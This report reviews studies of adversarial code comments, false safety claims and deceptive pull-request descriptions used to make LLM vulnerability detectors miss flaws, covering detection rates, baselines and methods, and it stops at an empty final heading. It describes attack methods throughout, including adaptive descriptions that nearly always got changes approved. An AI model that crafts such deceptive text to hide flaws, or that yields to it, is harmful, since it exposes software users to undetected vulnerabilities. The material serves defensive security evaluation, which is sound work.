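# Adversarial comments and code obfuscation as attacks on AI vulnerability detectors: what the evidence shows

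## What does an AI vulnerability detector read, and what counts as fooling it?

An AI vulnerability detector uses a large language model to read source code and report security flaws in it. Software teams use these detectors to check new code before merging it into a product, and to search old code for flaws that earlier reviewers missed. The model reads everything in a file, including the comments programmers write for one another, so an attacker who wants a flaw to survive review can use comments as well as code to mislead it. The attacker can leave the flaw in place and add an adversarial comment, a false or manipulative comment meant to make the detector miss the flaw. Or the attacker can rewrite the code so that it looks different but does the same thing. Published estimates of how often these attacks work range from almost never to almost always, partly because researchers define success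 differently.

### One flaw and its readers

A vulnerability, as Panebianco, Isgrò and colleagues define it in *Guessing As A Service* (2025), is an implementation error that lets users perform malicious actions beyond what the software's specification intends. Take a web page that looks up a customer by name. The program has to send the database a command in SQL, the language that most databases accept, and a careless programmer might assemble the command like this:

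`query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

In SQL injection, a visitor types a quotation mark followed by SQL where a name is expected. The database treats this text as part of its command, which may let the visitor read or alter other people's records. The usual fix is to send the database the command and the name separately, so that the name can never act as a command. SQL injection has its own entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of types of software flaw. A different list, CVE, numbers individual flaws in particular products.

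Suppose a comment above the line falsely describes the query as safe. A compiler, which turns source code into a program a machine can run, discards it, so the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. GCC, a widely used C compiler, replaces every comment with a single space before compiling the code, according to the *Initial processing* page of its manual.

A static analyser, a conventional tool that checks code against rules without running it (often called SAST), usually ignores the comment too. PyCQA's *Bandit*, a free analyser for Python, converts each file into a syntax tree, a map of the program's grammatical structure, and runs its checks on that tree, which leaves out comments. However, according to PyCQA's documentation, a programmer who is certain that a finding is acceptable can suppress it by putting a special marker comment on the line. So a comment can hide a flaw even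 from a static analyser, but only in a fixed form that a team can search for.

More elaborate analysers follow data through a program. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) describes how they trace untrusted input from one operation to the next and raise an alarm if it reaches a sensitive operation without passing through a cleaning step. They can detect that a cleaning step ran, but usually cannot determine whether it was good enough. In OpenAI's example, a program checks a web address against a list of permitted ones and then decodes it, so the address it finally uses may differ from the one it checked. OpenAI is explaining its own product, but the problem also occurs in practice. A 2024 flaw in Express, a popular web framework, let malformed addresses bypass common checks of this kind.

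In the simplest arrangement, a language model receives an instruction and source code, and returns a verdict with reasons. Panebianco and colleagues wrote a prompt that told the model to act as a security engineer, listed the CWE entries that might apply, supplied a snippet of C or C++ and asked for a yes or a no. When a model flagged a snippet that had no vulnerability, a second prompt asked which weakness it had found. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, asked eight models for their findings in JSON, a machine-readable format, and then automatically searched each answer for keywords that matched the known flaw. Commercial products return more detail. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), each finding comes with an explanation, a confidence rating, a severity, a likely impact and a way to reproduce the problem.

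The simple arrangement doesn't remove the comment, so the model reads it along with the query it describes and the names of variables and functions. Comments and names are worth leaving in because they record what the programmer intended, and many flaws are gaps between the intention and the code. OpenAI says its own detector, Codex Security, looks for such gaps. It also says that the model "does not necessarily believe comments" and that a comment denying a real bug will not confuse it, but its article gives no measurements to support these assurances.

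### How the designs differ

The simplest detector is a general-purpose model with a security prompt. In August 2025, Anthropic released one as a command in Claude Code, its programming assistant, with a prompt to look for common flaws such as SQL injection. Thornton's standard case is a basic version of this design, with one model, one ordinary review prompt and no other tool to check the answer. He considers this setup both the most common and the most exposed to attack.

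A second route is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on labelled examples of flawed and sound code. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning on vulnerability datasets was the most common way to adapt models to the task. However, a fine-tuned model may learn the peculiarities of its training set. Panebianco and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model named PDBERT, and on a standard dataset 91% of the functions it flagged were flawed. But on a small curated set of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, it recognised none of the vulnerable ones. A more recent example is *VulnLLM-R* (2025), a small model trained to reason about vulnerabilities before answering. Its developers report that it detected vulnerable functions better than both static analysers and larger general models.

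Other systems give the model a static analyser's results. In Thornton's version, the prompt names the suspected flaw and its line, and the model has to confirm or reject it. GitHub (2025) described a related approach for Copilot code review, which combines the model's findings with those of CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, and ESLint, a rule checker for JavaScript. OpenAI chose not to give Codex Security a static analyser's findings, arguing that they draw the model towards code that another tool has already examined and bring in that tool's assumptions about which checks can be trusted.

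The last design is the agent, a model that can take actions and use what it learns to choose the next one. An agent may open a file, search for every place that calls a function, run a test, and then revise its assessment of the code. It can therefore check an adversarial comment's claim that another component has already cleaned the input, which a model that sees only one file cannot do. But an agent also reads far more text, some of which an attacker may have written.

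Several products of this kind were in use in 2026:

- Codex Security grew out of Aardvark, an agent that OpenAI had tried with a small group of customers, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026). The product page, OpenAI's *Codex Security*, still described it as a research preview in November 2026. It first builds a threat model of the project, which is an account of where attackers could get in and what they could reach. It then scans either the whole repository (the project's complete store of code) or individual changes, and it tries to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated environment.
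- Claude Security entered public beta in April 2026 with the model Opus 4.7. By November the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Security*, named Claude Mythos as the model behind its scans. It traces data across files and repositories and can read the record of past changes.
- GitHub put AI detections into public preview in July 2026, as GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026) announced. A pull request is a proposed change that awaits review. The current documentation, GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, describes a scanner with specialised prompts that may search the rest of the repository for context. It covers languages that CodeQL does not, such as PHP, and its findings are advisory: they cannot block a merge.

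None of the three product pages gives a miss rate. Two stress that the product validates its findings before anyone sees them, which helps against false alarms. Validation does little for flaws the model missed, because it checks only what the model has already flagged.

### What an attacker can change, and from where

An attacker who can edit source code can change its natural-language text or the form of the code. The text consists of comments, function descriptions, and the names of variables and functions. A behaviour-preserving change to the form alters how the code looks but not what it does when run, for example by changing the layout or arranging equivalent statements differently. Such changes are obfuscation when their purpose is to make the code harder to understand. Names belong partly to both categories, since renaming a variable or function changes both the text and the code.

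An added comment or a code rewrite counts as fooling the detector only if the flaw is still there after the edit. If a rewrite repairs a vulnerable SQL query, the detector is right not to flag it. Researchers who alter code automatically need to check that the flaw remains. This is easier to confirm for comments, which the compiler discards, than for rewritten code.

Thornton's threat model assumes that the attacker controls only the comments, not the detector's instructions or output. The comments also have to look plausible to human colleagues, which rules out blatant commands addressed to the AI. The attacker could be an insider, such as a disgruntled developer who hides a flaw in his own work. The comments could also come from a compromised dependency, a third-party library that the project relies on. In that case the flaw and the comment that excuses it arrive together, and the detector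 processes them only if the team scans code it did not write.

An outside contributor to a public project is in a weaker position but needs no prior access. Microsoft (2026) points out that AI reviewers of pull requests commonly read the title, description and discussion as well as the changed code, and that untrusted users write some of this material. Products differ in how much of it they process. GitHub's AI Scan ignores custom instruction files in the repository and skips pull requests from forks, the separate copies of a project in which outsiders normally prepare their changes. Comments in those pull requests therefore cannot mislead it, but it also won't detect any flaws in the submitted code.

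Whether the attacker can see the detector's answers matters a great deal. In a fixed attack, the attacker writes the text or alters the code in advance, without seeing them. Thornton's comments were fixed attacks. His attacker knows that a language model will review the code, but not which model or how the team has configured it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attempt in response to what the detector reports. An insider could plausibly do this with AI Scan, which runs again after each new commit (a saved set of changes) and posts its findings on the pull request. The failure of a fixed attack therefore doesn't show that a persistent attacker with feedback would also fail.

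### Counting the misses

A miss is a real flaw that the detector does not report. The baseline detection rate is the share of known flaws that the detector reports before any attack. An induced miss is a flaw that the detector reported in the original code but missed in the altered version. These definitions change the numbers a good deal. For example, a researcher might run the detector on ten files with one known flaw each, add an adversarial comment to every file, and run the detector again.

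| Files | Original code | With the comment | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | reported | reported | attack failed |
| 7 and 8 | reported | missed | two induced misses |
| 9 | missed | reported | newly found |
| 10 | missed | missed | missed both times |

The baseline detection rate is 80%. With the comments in place, the detector reports seven flaws, a drop of ten percentage points. The attack success rate is the share of previously detected flaws that the comments cause the detector to miss, which here is two of eight, or 25%. A researcher who skipped the baseline run would find three misses in the same ten files and might report a success rate of 30%.

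The 30% figure is the unreliable one, because its three misses include file 10, whose flaw the detector had already missed without the comment. File 10 therefore can't show whether the comment was ineffective or would have fooled a better detector.

Even the two induced misses may be due to chance. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so it may miss a flaw near the edge of its ability in the second run by luck, just as it caught the one in file 9. Running the unaltered files twice would show how often this happens, and statistical tests can help separate such noise from a real effect. A high baseline detection rate can also make a detector look better than it is. A detector that flagged every file would score 100% and never have an induced miss, but its reports would be useless to the team reading them. Thornton did not measure false alarms, so his detection rates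 may partly reflect such over-flagging.

Real models can miss many flaws at baseline, before any comments are added. Thornton wrote 100 short samples with one flaw in each and gave them to the models in February 2026, at first with no comments. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 5 of the flaws, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, a much smaller open model, missed 47. Had he tested the smaller model only on files with adversarial comments, it would have missed dozens of flaws and the comments would have seemed very effective. His paper also uses "baseline" in a second sense. When he evaluates defences, his "baseline misses" are 57 cases in which a model missed the flaw with an adversarial comment in the file. Some of those may be induced misses, and only the run without comments can identify them.

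## Do misleading comments written in advance make detectors miss flaws?

Misleading comments written in advance have rarely made detectors miss flaws in tests so far, but most of those tests used short artificial files and models that newer ones have since replaced. The most direct test, *Can Adversarial Code Comments Fool AI Security Reviewers* (Thornton, February 2026), gave eight models the same flawed programs with different comments. The effect of comments written to hide the flaw ranged from a four-point fall in detection rates to a five-point rise, and no change was statistically significant.

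### The same program with different comments

Of Thornton's 100 short programs, 50 are in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java. Their flaws are of 91 different types, including SQL injection, weak cryptography, missing permission checks and race conditions, which appear only when concurrent operations happen in a particular order. He rated 28 of the flaws critical, 55 high and 17 medium. He then prepared several versions of every program that ran identically and differed only in their comments. One version had no comments at all. The others had comments of these kinds:

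- Accurate comments describe the code correctly and warn about the flaw.
- Neutral comments explain what the code does without mentioning security.
- Misleading comments misdescribe the code itself, for instance by crediting it with a safe technique that it does not use.
- Adversarial comments try to talk the detector out of a finding. They invoke a past security review, an invented ticket number or a protection that supposedly sits elsewhere in the system.

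For 30 of the programs, Thornton also added three kinds of more elaborate comments. The first kind fabricates a detailed review record, with named reviewers and a formal sign-off. The second accurately explains the harmless parts of the file at length, then dismisses the flawed part in a few words. The third cites real standards and real CVE entries to support a false technical argument that the code is safe. These and the misleading comments are all adversarial in the broad sense, but Thornton uses "adversarial" only for comments that claim someone or something has already dealt with the problem. The word has that narrower meaning in his results below.

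Five of the eight models were commercial: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek Chat and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other three, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, were open-weight models that Thornton ran locally. Thornton tested the commercial models on every kind of comment, using up to three prompts. The tests of the open models covered only the bare code and the adversarial comments, with an ordinary request for a security review as the prompt.

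The study made 9,366 primary evaluations, each of them one model's answer to one version of one program. But the most relevant comparison here, between bare code and code with adversarial comments under the ordinary prompt, uses only 773 matched pairs of answers, all about the same 100 programs.

### Detections lost and gained

| Model | Bare code | Adversarial comments | Detections lost | Detections gained |
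|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

With adversarial comments added, the five commercial models together lost 14 detections and gained 13. They had reported about 440 flaws on the bare code, so the attack success rate was roughly 3%. Sonar Pro did worst, falling four points, which is close to Thornton's five-point threshold for practical importance. But its result is the least reliable in the table. Perplexity's service kept failing, which left only 75 usable pairs, and Thornton had left the model's web search on, though he found no sign in its answers that it had looked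 anything up.

The open models' results are harder to interpret. With the comments added, these models lost 34 of their 195 detections, an attack success rate of about 17%, but gained 40 others. Between 22 and 29 of each model's 100 verdicts changed. The comments may have helped the models with some programs and misled them about others, or the models may give different answers from one run to the next regardless of the comments. Thornton ran each condition only once, so his data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

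Misleading comments, which misdescribe the code, lowered detection in all five commercial models, but only by one to four points. Accurate comments warned about the flaw in plain words, yet the models scored between 92% and 96% with them, at most three points above their scores on bare code. This is surprising, because a detector that reads a warning should report the flaw. Either these models gave comments very little weight, true or false, or the scoring failed to credit some correct answers.

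Adversarial comments can have a small average effect and still hide individual flaws, which is what matters to an attacker with only one flaw to hide. Three commercial models reported an authorisation flaw in one Java program without comments but missed it when the adversarial comments were included.

### Why elaborate comments seemed to help

The commercial models appeared to detect more flaws when the code contained any of the three elaborate kinds of comment. Their detection rates were mostly between 95% and 100%, and Thornton puts the apparent gain over bare code at 2 to 11 points. If the gain is real, a faked security review makes a detector more likely to catch flaws. Thornton calls this a backfire pattern and considers the possibility that a comment full of security terms prompts the model to look for security problems.

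However, he had used the elaborate comments only on the first 30 programs, and those were easier. Of these, 21 were in Python, 9 were in JavaScript and none were in Java, the models' worst language. On bare code, the commercial models found 83.3% of the Java flaws, 13 percentage points less than in Python. They found every Java injection flaw, so the gap came from a handful of cryptography and access-control programs.

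DeepSeek Chat detected 96.7% of the flaws in the same 30 programs whether they had a faked review record or no comments. Its score appears to rise by almost eight points only when the result with the record is compared with its 89.0% on all 100 programs without comments. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found every flaw in the 30 programs without comments, so adding the record could not have raised their scores. Without comments, the five commercial models averaged 98.0% on these 30 programs and 90.5% on the other 70.

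Thornton concludes that elaborate comments suppress detection no better than simple ones. His results fit that conclusion, but the 30 test programs were easy, and the model was almost never in doubt about them. The test could therefore miss an attack that is only strong enough to change uncertain verdicts.

The paper also contradicts itself about these 30 programs. Its list of persistently missed flaws includes three in programs numbered 30 or lower, one of them in Java. According to that list, at least three of the five commercial models missed each of these flaws on bare code. But at most two could have missed them if three of the five found everything in programs 1 to 30, and none of those programs should be in Java. Thornton may have numbered the programs differently in the two places. The exact size of the bias is uncertain until someone checks the raw data, but the comparison of bare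 code with adversarial comments does not depend on it.

### How far the design can carry the result

One author wrote all the programs, which are 15 to 60 lines long. He modelled them on well-known kinds of flaw but left out the other files, flaws and dependencies of a surrounding project. In a file this short, long comments about harmless code can't draw much attention away from the flawed line. Thornton also reports that static analysers can detect every flaw. This was a sensible check that the flaws were real, but it probably skewed the benchmark towards flaws with recognisable patterns, which may be the hardest to make a model miss. He makes no claim about large production codebases or adaptive attacks.

 

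Thornton's keyword scoring may also distort the comparison. A model gets no credit if it describes the flaw in unexpected words, and it gets undeserved credit if it merely repeats the flaw's name from a comment denying the flaw. He argues that such errors cancel out because he used the same keywords for both versions of a program. That is true for unexpected wording, but only the commented version has a comment to repeat. Repetition can therefore raise only that version's score, which could hide misses that the comments caused.

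Thornton audited 74 answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat to see how common these errors were. One of the 11 answers that contained no keyword had described the flaw. One of 14 answers to programs with elaborate comments had only echoed the comment. He doesn't report how often answers echoed the simpler adversarial comments, which his main result is based on.

He defends the single runs by arguing that leading models give nearly the same yes-or-no judgement every time at the low randomness setting he chose. That is plausible for Claude Opus 4.6, which changed one verdict in 100, but much less plausible for the open models.

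A model that flags too much code could also appear to resist the comments, since every program in the benchmark contains a flaw. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports such a case. False safety claims did not change Kimi K2.6's verdicts, but the model recognised only 22% of the repaired functions as safe. Thornton's data can't show whether any of his models appeared to resist the comments for the same reason.

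### Other code and newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Thornton's comparison, either on his own programs or on models released since mid-2026. Two later experiments are similar enough to be informative.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, tested a fixed comment on longer-established detectors and more realistic code. They had a model write new C and C++ functions for tasks drawn from real security fixes, each with a flaw that can crash the program by using a null pointer. Adding one short comment describing the pointer as safe made four detectors miss between 2.6% and 17.3% of the flaws they had reported without it. Some of these losses are probably chance, because results also varied when there were no comments. The most affected detector, a group of cooperating agents built on GPT-4o, found 105 of the 125 uncommented flaws in one part of the study and 98 in another.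 Even so, the results broadly support Thornton's finding that a comment written in advance usually fails, and fails more often against some detectors than others.

Liu and Gao's experiment, from October 2026, covers newer models and is less reassuring. They took real C and C++ functions from a public dataset that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version. They added notes to the prompt, not comments to the code, and made the notes look like they came from a static analyser. Some notes were true, but others falsely stated that a missing safety check was present and cited a line for it. Anyone who read the function could see that the false notes were wrong.

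Seven of the models had played no part in the earlier stages of the study. Four of these detected significantly fewer real flaws with false assurances than with true notes about the same operations. Detection fell by 19 percentage points each for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-Flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-Max. Each figure comes from at most 83 functions, and the size of the effect can vary with the sample. For another model, deepseek-chat, detection fell by 11 points on the first set of functions but by only 6 on a later set, where the drop was no longer significant.

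Liu and Gao's result doesn't refute Thornton's, because the studies differ. Liu and Gao's prompt presented the notes as the output of a tool, which gave them more apparent authority than comments in the file under review. Liu and Gao also compared false notes with true ones, whereas Thornton compared comments with bare code, and they ran the seven models with reasoning modes turned off. But Thornton suggests that models trained to follow instructions generally resist deceptive comments, and a 19-point loss caused by a claim that the code itself contradicts makes any broad version of that idea doubtful. Liu and Gao didn't use any model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to audit code, so their results don't show how the successors of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro respond to fixed comments.

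### Why the models might resist

Thornton's result surprised him because comments have a strong effect when models write code. He cites the HACKODE attack, which used planted comments to make coding assistants produce vulnerable code in about 76% of attempts. His paper gives a range of 75% to 100% for such attacks, but the 100% figure comes from a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers. In *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), ten open-weight models also wrote code with weaknesses of medium or higher severity in 77% to 92% of cases when the surrounding code contained insecure instructions, compared with 2% to 5% without them.

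The contrast makes some sense because a detector can check the comment against the flawed line, whereas a model writing code has nothing yet to check it against. Still, Thornton did not test code generation himself, so his comparison involves different models, comments and measures of success.

He offers three explanations for the detectors' robustness but tested none of them. Models are trained on millions of real projects in which comments often disagree with the code, so they may have learned to discount comments. They may compare each comment with the code and detect conflicts. Or they may recognise familiar flaws by their pattern so strongly that a comment does not change the result.

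A rough check against his own figures does not support the idea that the models resist the comments mainly by comparing them with the code. If that were so, claims about protections outside the file, which a model can't check, should have fooled the models more often than false descriptions of the code itself. But the commercial models detected 92% to 94% of the flaws with adversarial comments, which rely on outside protections and past reviews, and 87% to 94% with misleading ones. The differences are too small to rule the explanation out.

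Liu and Gao examined this ability more directly, though they used tool notes and tested only one model. When asked in a separate step to check each claim against the code, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances. During an ordinary audit, when it wasn't asked to check the claims, it disputed false assurances in only 28% of its answers by a conservative count, compared with 80% for false alarms, which claimed that an existing check was missing.

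Indirect evidence suggests that misleading comments are less effective when a flaw has a recognisable surface pattern. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) varied the information around the code, such as the author's reputation or an earlier verdict, and all eight models tested changed some of their answers. Their answers were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible to this information when finding the flaw took reasoning as when it had a recognisable surface pattern. If the same holds for comments, Thornton's short programs with textbook flaws would make detectors look more robust than they are on subtler code. The paper does say that leading models have become resilient to adversarial comments inside code, but it cites earlier work for this and did not test it.

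## When does misleading text change a model's judgement of code?

Misleading text is most effective when it makes a claim the model can't easily check against the code, and it usually sways weak models more than strong ones. Thornton's comments barely changed detection, but he tested only one task, which was finding a textbook flaw in a short file. Other researchers have tried longer files, different tasks and deceptive descriptions of code changes, with results ranging from no drop in detections to the loss of nearly all of them.

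### Cloudflare's malicious scripts

Cloudflare uses language models to help find abusive Workers, the small programs that customers upload to run on its network. In March 2026, its threat researchers found a script with thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, meant to convince AI reviewers that the code was harmless. They tested this tactic on 100 scripts that they had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, mostly phishing pages and proxies, and published the results on 29 April (Cloudflare, 2026). They scattered between 1 and 1,000 false assurances through each script and asked seven unnamed models whether it was malicious. Three were "frontier" models, Cloudflare's term for flagship systems, and four were cheaper, faster ones.

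| Model | No added comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Twenty comments barely changed the mean detection rate, which fell from 68.0% to 67.4%. With 1,000 comments it rose to 74.6%, which Cloudflare attributes to models treating so many assurances as a sign of fraud. No frontier model lost detections at either level. However, two of them sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer at the highest level, which could help an attacker if the system lets unclassified scripts through.

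The first non-frontier model is the exception, as its detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. But the 90% is odd, because this model had the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), about 376 KB, and 33 of the scripts were larger than 3 MB. Even if it caught all 67 smaller scripts, it must have flagged about 23 of the large ones after receiving at most an eighth of each. It may have tended to call any script malicious until the comments weakened that tendency. Cloudflare included no harmless scripts, so its data can't show whether this happened.

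File size made a much bigger difference than comments did.

| File size | Scripts | No added comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

In Cloudflare's summary, detection is near 100% for scripts under 500 KB and 12% to 18% for those over 3 MB. The table supports both figures, but the 18% is the rate with no added comments, so the models missed most of the large scripts even without misleading text.

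Models may have missed malicious code in very large scripts partly because they never received the malicious lines. The largest context window held 2.8 MB, so Cloudflare had to cut down scripts of more than 3 MB. Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code surrounded by harmless library code when the whole file fitted, but it gives no separate detection rate for those cases.

File size also undermines the study's claim that subtle deception works best. Detection was 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file and 67.3% when there were none. But the files in which a few comments make up less than 1% are mainly big ones, which models often miss even without comments. A sample with equal numbers of scripts under 500 KB and over 3 MB would average about 55% detection with a single comment in each. Among scripts of similar size, a single comment never lowered detection by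 more than six percentage points.

The published counts also don't quite match. Running seven models on 23 versions of each of 100 scripts would take 16,100 calls, but Cloudflare reports 18,400, which would fit eight models.

Judging whether a script is malicious involves judging its author's intentions, which finding an accidental flaw does not require. Hundreds of comments pleading with an AI reviewer are evidence of bad intent. A false comment about a database query is weaker evidence, because honest programmers also write incorrect comments. The rise in detection at 1,000 comments may therefore not carry over to vulnerability detection. The problem with large files is more likely to carry over, because a flaw can also be a few lines in a large amount of harmless code.

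### Predicting a program's output

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether misleading text interferes with models' understanding of code, without considering security. They gave 17 models short Python programs with inputs and asked for the outputs. If a function adds two numbers but a comment describes it as multiplying them, a model that relies on the comment will answer 6 for the inputs 2 and 3 instead of 5. The 1,279 questions came from two existing collections, one of machine-written programs and one of human solutions to programming puzzles. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, all since superseded.

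Accuracy fell by an average of 23.2% relative to its original level, so a model that had answered 60% of the questions correctly would drop to about 46%. Thornton attributes the whole loss to misleading language, but an earlier version of the paper by Lam and colleagues shows that half the weight in the average went to structural changes, such as added dead code, and half to misleading comments, misleading print statements and false hints about the output. Those three kinds of text alone, in the same proportions, lowered accuracy by about 22%, so excluding the structural changes makes little difference to the average. Misleading comments lowered accuracy by 24.1%, or 13.5 percentage points.

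Those losses occurred when the models had to answer immediately. When they first worked through the program step by step, the loss from misleading comments shrank to 14.9% and the loss from false hints fell from 19.7% to 6.2%. Working through the program helps a model notice what the code actually does, though not every time.

Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B), which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. These models got at least 93% of the unaltered questions right, and misleading print statements generally had little effect on their accuracy. Comments reduced it more, which Lam and colleagues think is because the models still tend to treat comments as authoritative.

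Plausible but false hints about the output lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B by at most about two percentage points, but often led them to produce around twice as much reasoning or more. In 4 of 479 questions, QwQ-32B ran past 32,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). In one of these, it worked out the correct answer, noticed that the hint contradicted it, and kept rechecking its work until its output degenerated into thousands of repetitions of "Hmm". Lam and colleagues call this reasoning collapse. For o3-mini, the hints lowered accuracy on the puzzle solutions by 20 points at its low reasoning setting and by 28 at its high one, so this model was easier to mislead when it reasoned more.

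When Lam and colleagues gave models the output and asked for an input that would produce it, misleading comments no longer reduced accuracy, which rose by about 4% on average. Several inputs can be correct in this version, and the comments sometimes pointed to a shortcut that happened to work. False hints still reduced accuracy by 20%.

### Do checkable tasks resist persuasion?

Thornton proposes that misleading text influences models less when their task has a verifiable answer. Code either contains a flaw or doesn't, whereas the quality of a scientific paper is partly a matter of opinion. He cites a study in which planted instructions strongly biased AI-written paper reviews.

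*CodeCrash* conflicts with this proposal. A program's output is about as verifiable as an answer can be, since anyone can run the program, yet misleading comments reduced the models' accuracy by almost a quarter. Thornton's suggestion that "security-trained" models may be more resistant doesn't resolve the conflict, because he tested only general-purpose and coding models.

Two models appear in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. In *CodeCrash*, misleading comments lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B by about 15% each when they answered immediately, and by 7% to 8% when they reasoned first. In Thornton's test, adversarial comments barely changed the same models' detection rates, so the age of the *CodeCrash* models can't fully explain the difference. The two studies also used different comments and different tasks. To predict an output, a model has to follow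 every step correctly, but it may be able to spot a textbook flaw by recognising one line. Misleading comments seem to do less harm when a model can easily check the answer itself, which can be hard even if the answer is verifiable.

Coding assistants are probably easier to manipulate through comments than detectors are, because they are meant to follow comments. A programmer who writes a comment describing a function usually wants the model to produce that function.

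The size of the gap is harder to judge, because assistants also write insecure code when nobody is attacking them. Thornton cites Pearce and colleagues, who found that GitHub Copilot produced vulnerable code in about 40% of their test scenarios. Attack success rates for code generation therefore need a no-attack baseline too.

### Telling the model that the code is safe

A pull request's description can mislead a reviewer in the same way as a comment, and two 2026 studies tested this. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) begins with a simpler experiment, with the false claim in the prompt. Six models received 247 files with known flaws and 250 repaired files, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt saying that a specific type of flaw was absent.

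| Model | Flawed files flagged: neutral prompt | Flawed files flagged: claim of safety | Repaired files flagged: neutral prompt | Repaired files flagged: claim of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
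| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini went from flagging nearly every file to flagging almost none, but it could barely tell flawed files from repaired ones under either prompt. The claim changed its default answer. According to Liu and Gao, Shahriar and colleagues similarly concluded that the cues they tested mainly changed how willing a model was to flag code, not how well it distinguished flawed code from sound code.

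The false claim did not reduce the number of flaws that the two newest models correctly identified. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked by hand whether each detection identified the actual flaw or an unrelated issue. With the neutral prompt, only 54.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's detections and 42.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's identified the actual flaw. With the false claim, the shares rose to 61.5% and 58.5%. Multiplying these shares by the number of detections gives about 128 correctly identified flaws for Opus 4.5 without the claim and 135 with it, and about 102 and 109 for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's 22-point fall in detection therefore involved no net loss of correctly identified flaws. The claim may even have helped by naming the type of flaw to look for.

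### Deceptive pull requests

In their second experiment, Alexopoulos and colleagues placed the misleading text where an attacker could. They reintroduced 33 known flaws into private copies of 20 real projects and submitted each change to the project's own AI reviewer, either Claude Code or CodeRabbit. When the changes had a bare description, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16.

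Adding fixed templates that made claims such as expert approval reversed only one rejection in 264 attempts, and the reviewer rejected that same pull request in all five repeat runs. Claude Code accepted one change with a bare description but rejected it when the description made a false security claim, because it detected that the code did the opposite. By contrast, descriptions revised in response to the reviewer's answers nearly always succeeded.

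Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, found fixed descriptions much more effective. They reversed 150 public security fixes, each reversal bringing back an old flaw, and had models write 15 kinds of deceptive description for each change. Eight review agents could search the project before deciding whether to approve the change. The test set was the 1,062 pull requests that at least one of two cheaper agents, built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, had wrongly approved in a first round.

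Several differences could explain the disagreement. The descriptions in *SEVRA-BENCH* were tailored to each change, whereas the templates made generic claims. Melo and colleagues' review prompt didn't mention security, while at least one prompt used by Alexopoulos and colleagues asked for a vulnerability check. Keeping only pull requests that had fooled an agent also makes the failure rates higher than they would be for all 2,250.

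A model can also reject a change without identifying its security flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave the security problem as their reason in more than 80% of SQL injection cases, but in only 30% and 20%, respectively, of cases where the program uses memory it has already released. Some of the other rejections correctly described the programming error but didn't explain the danger.

### Claims the model can check

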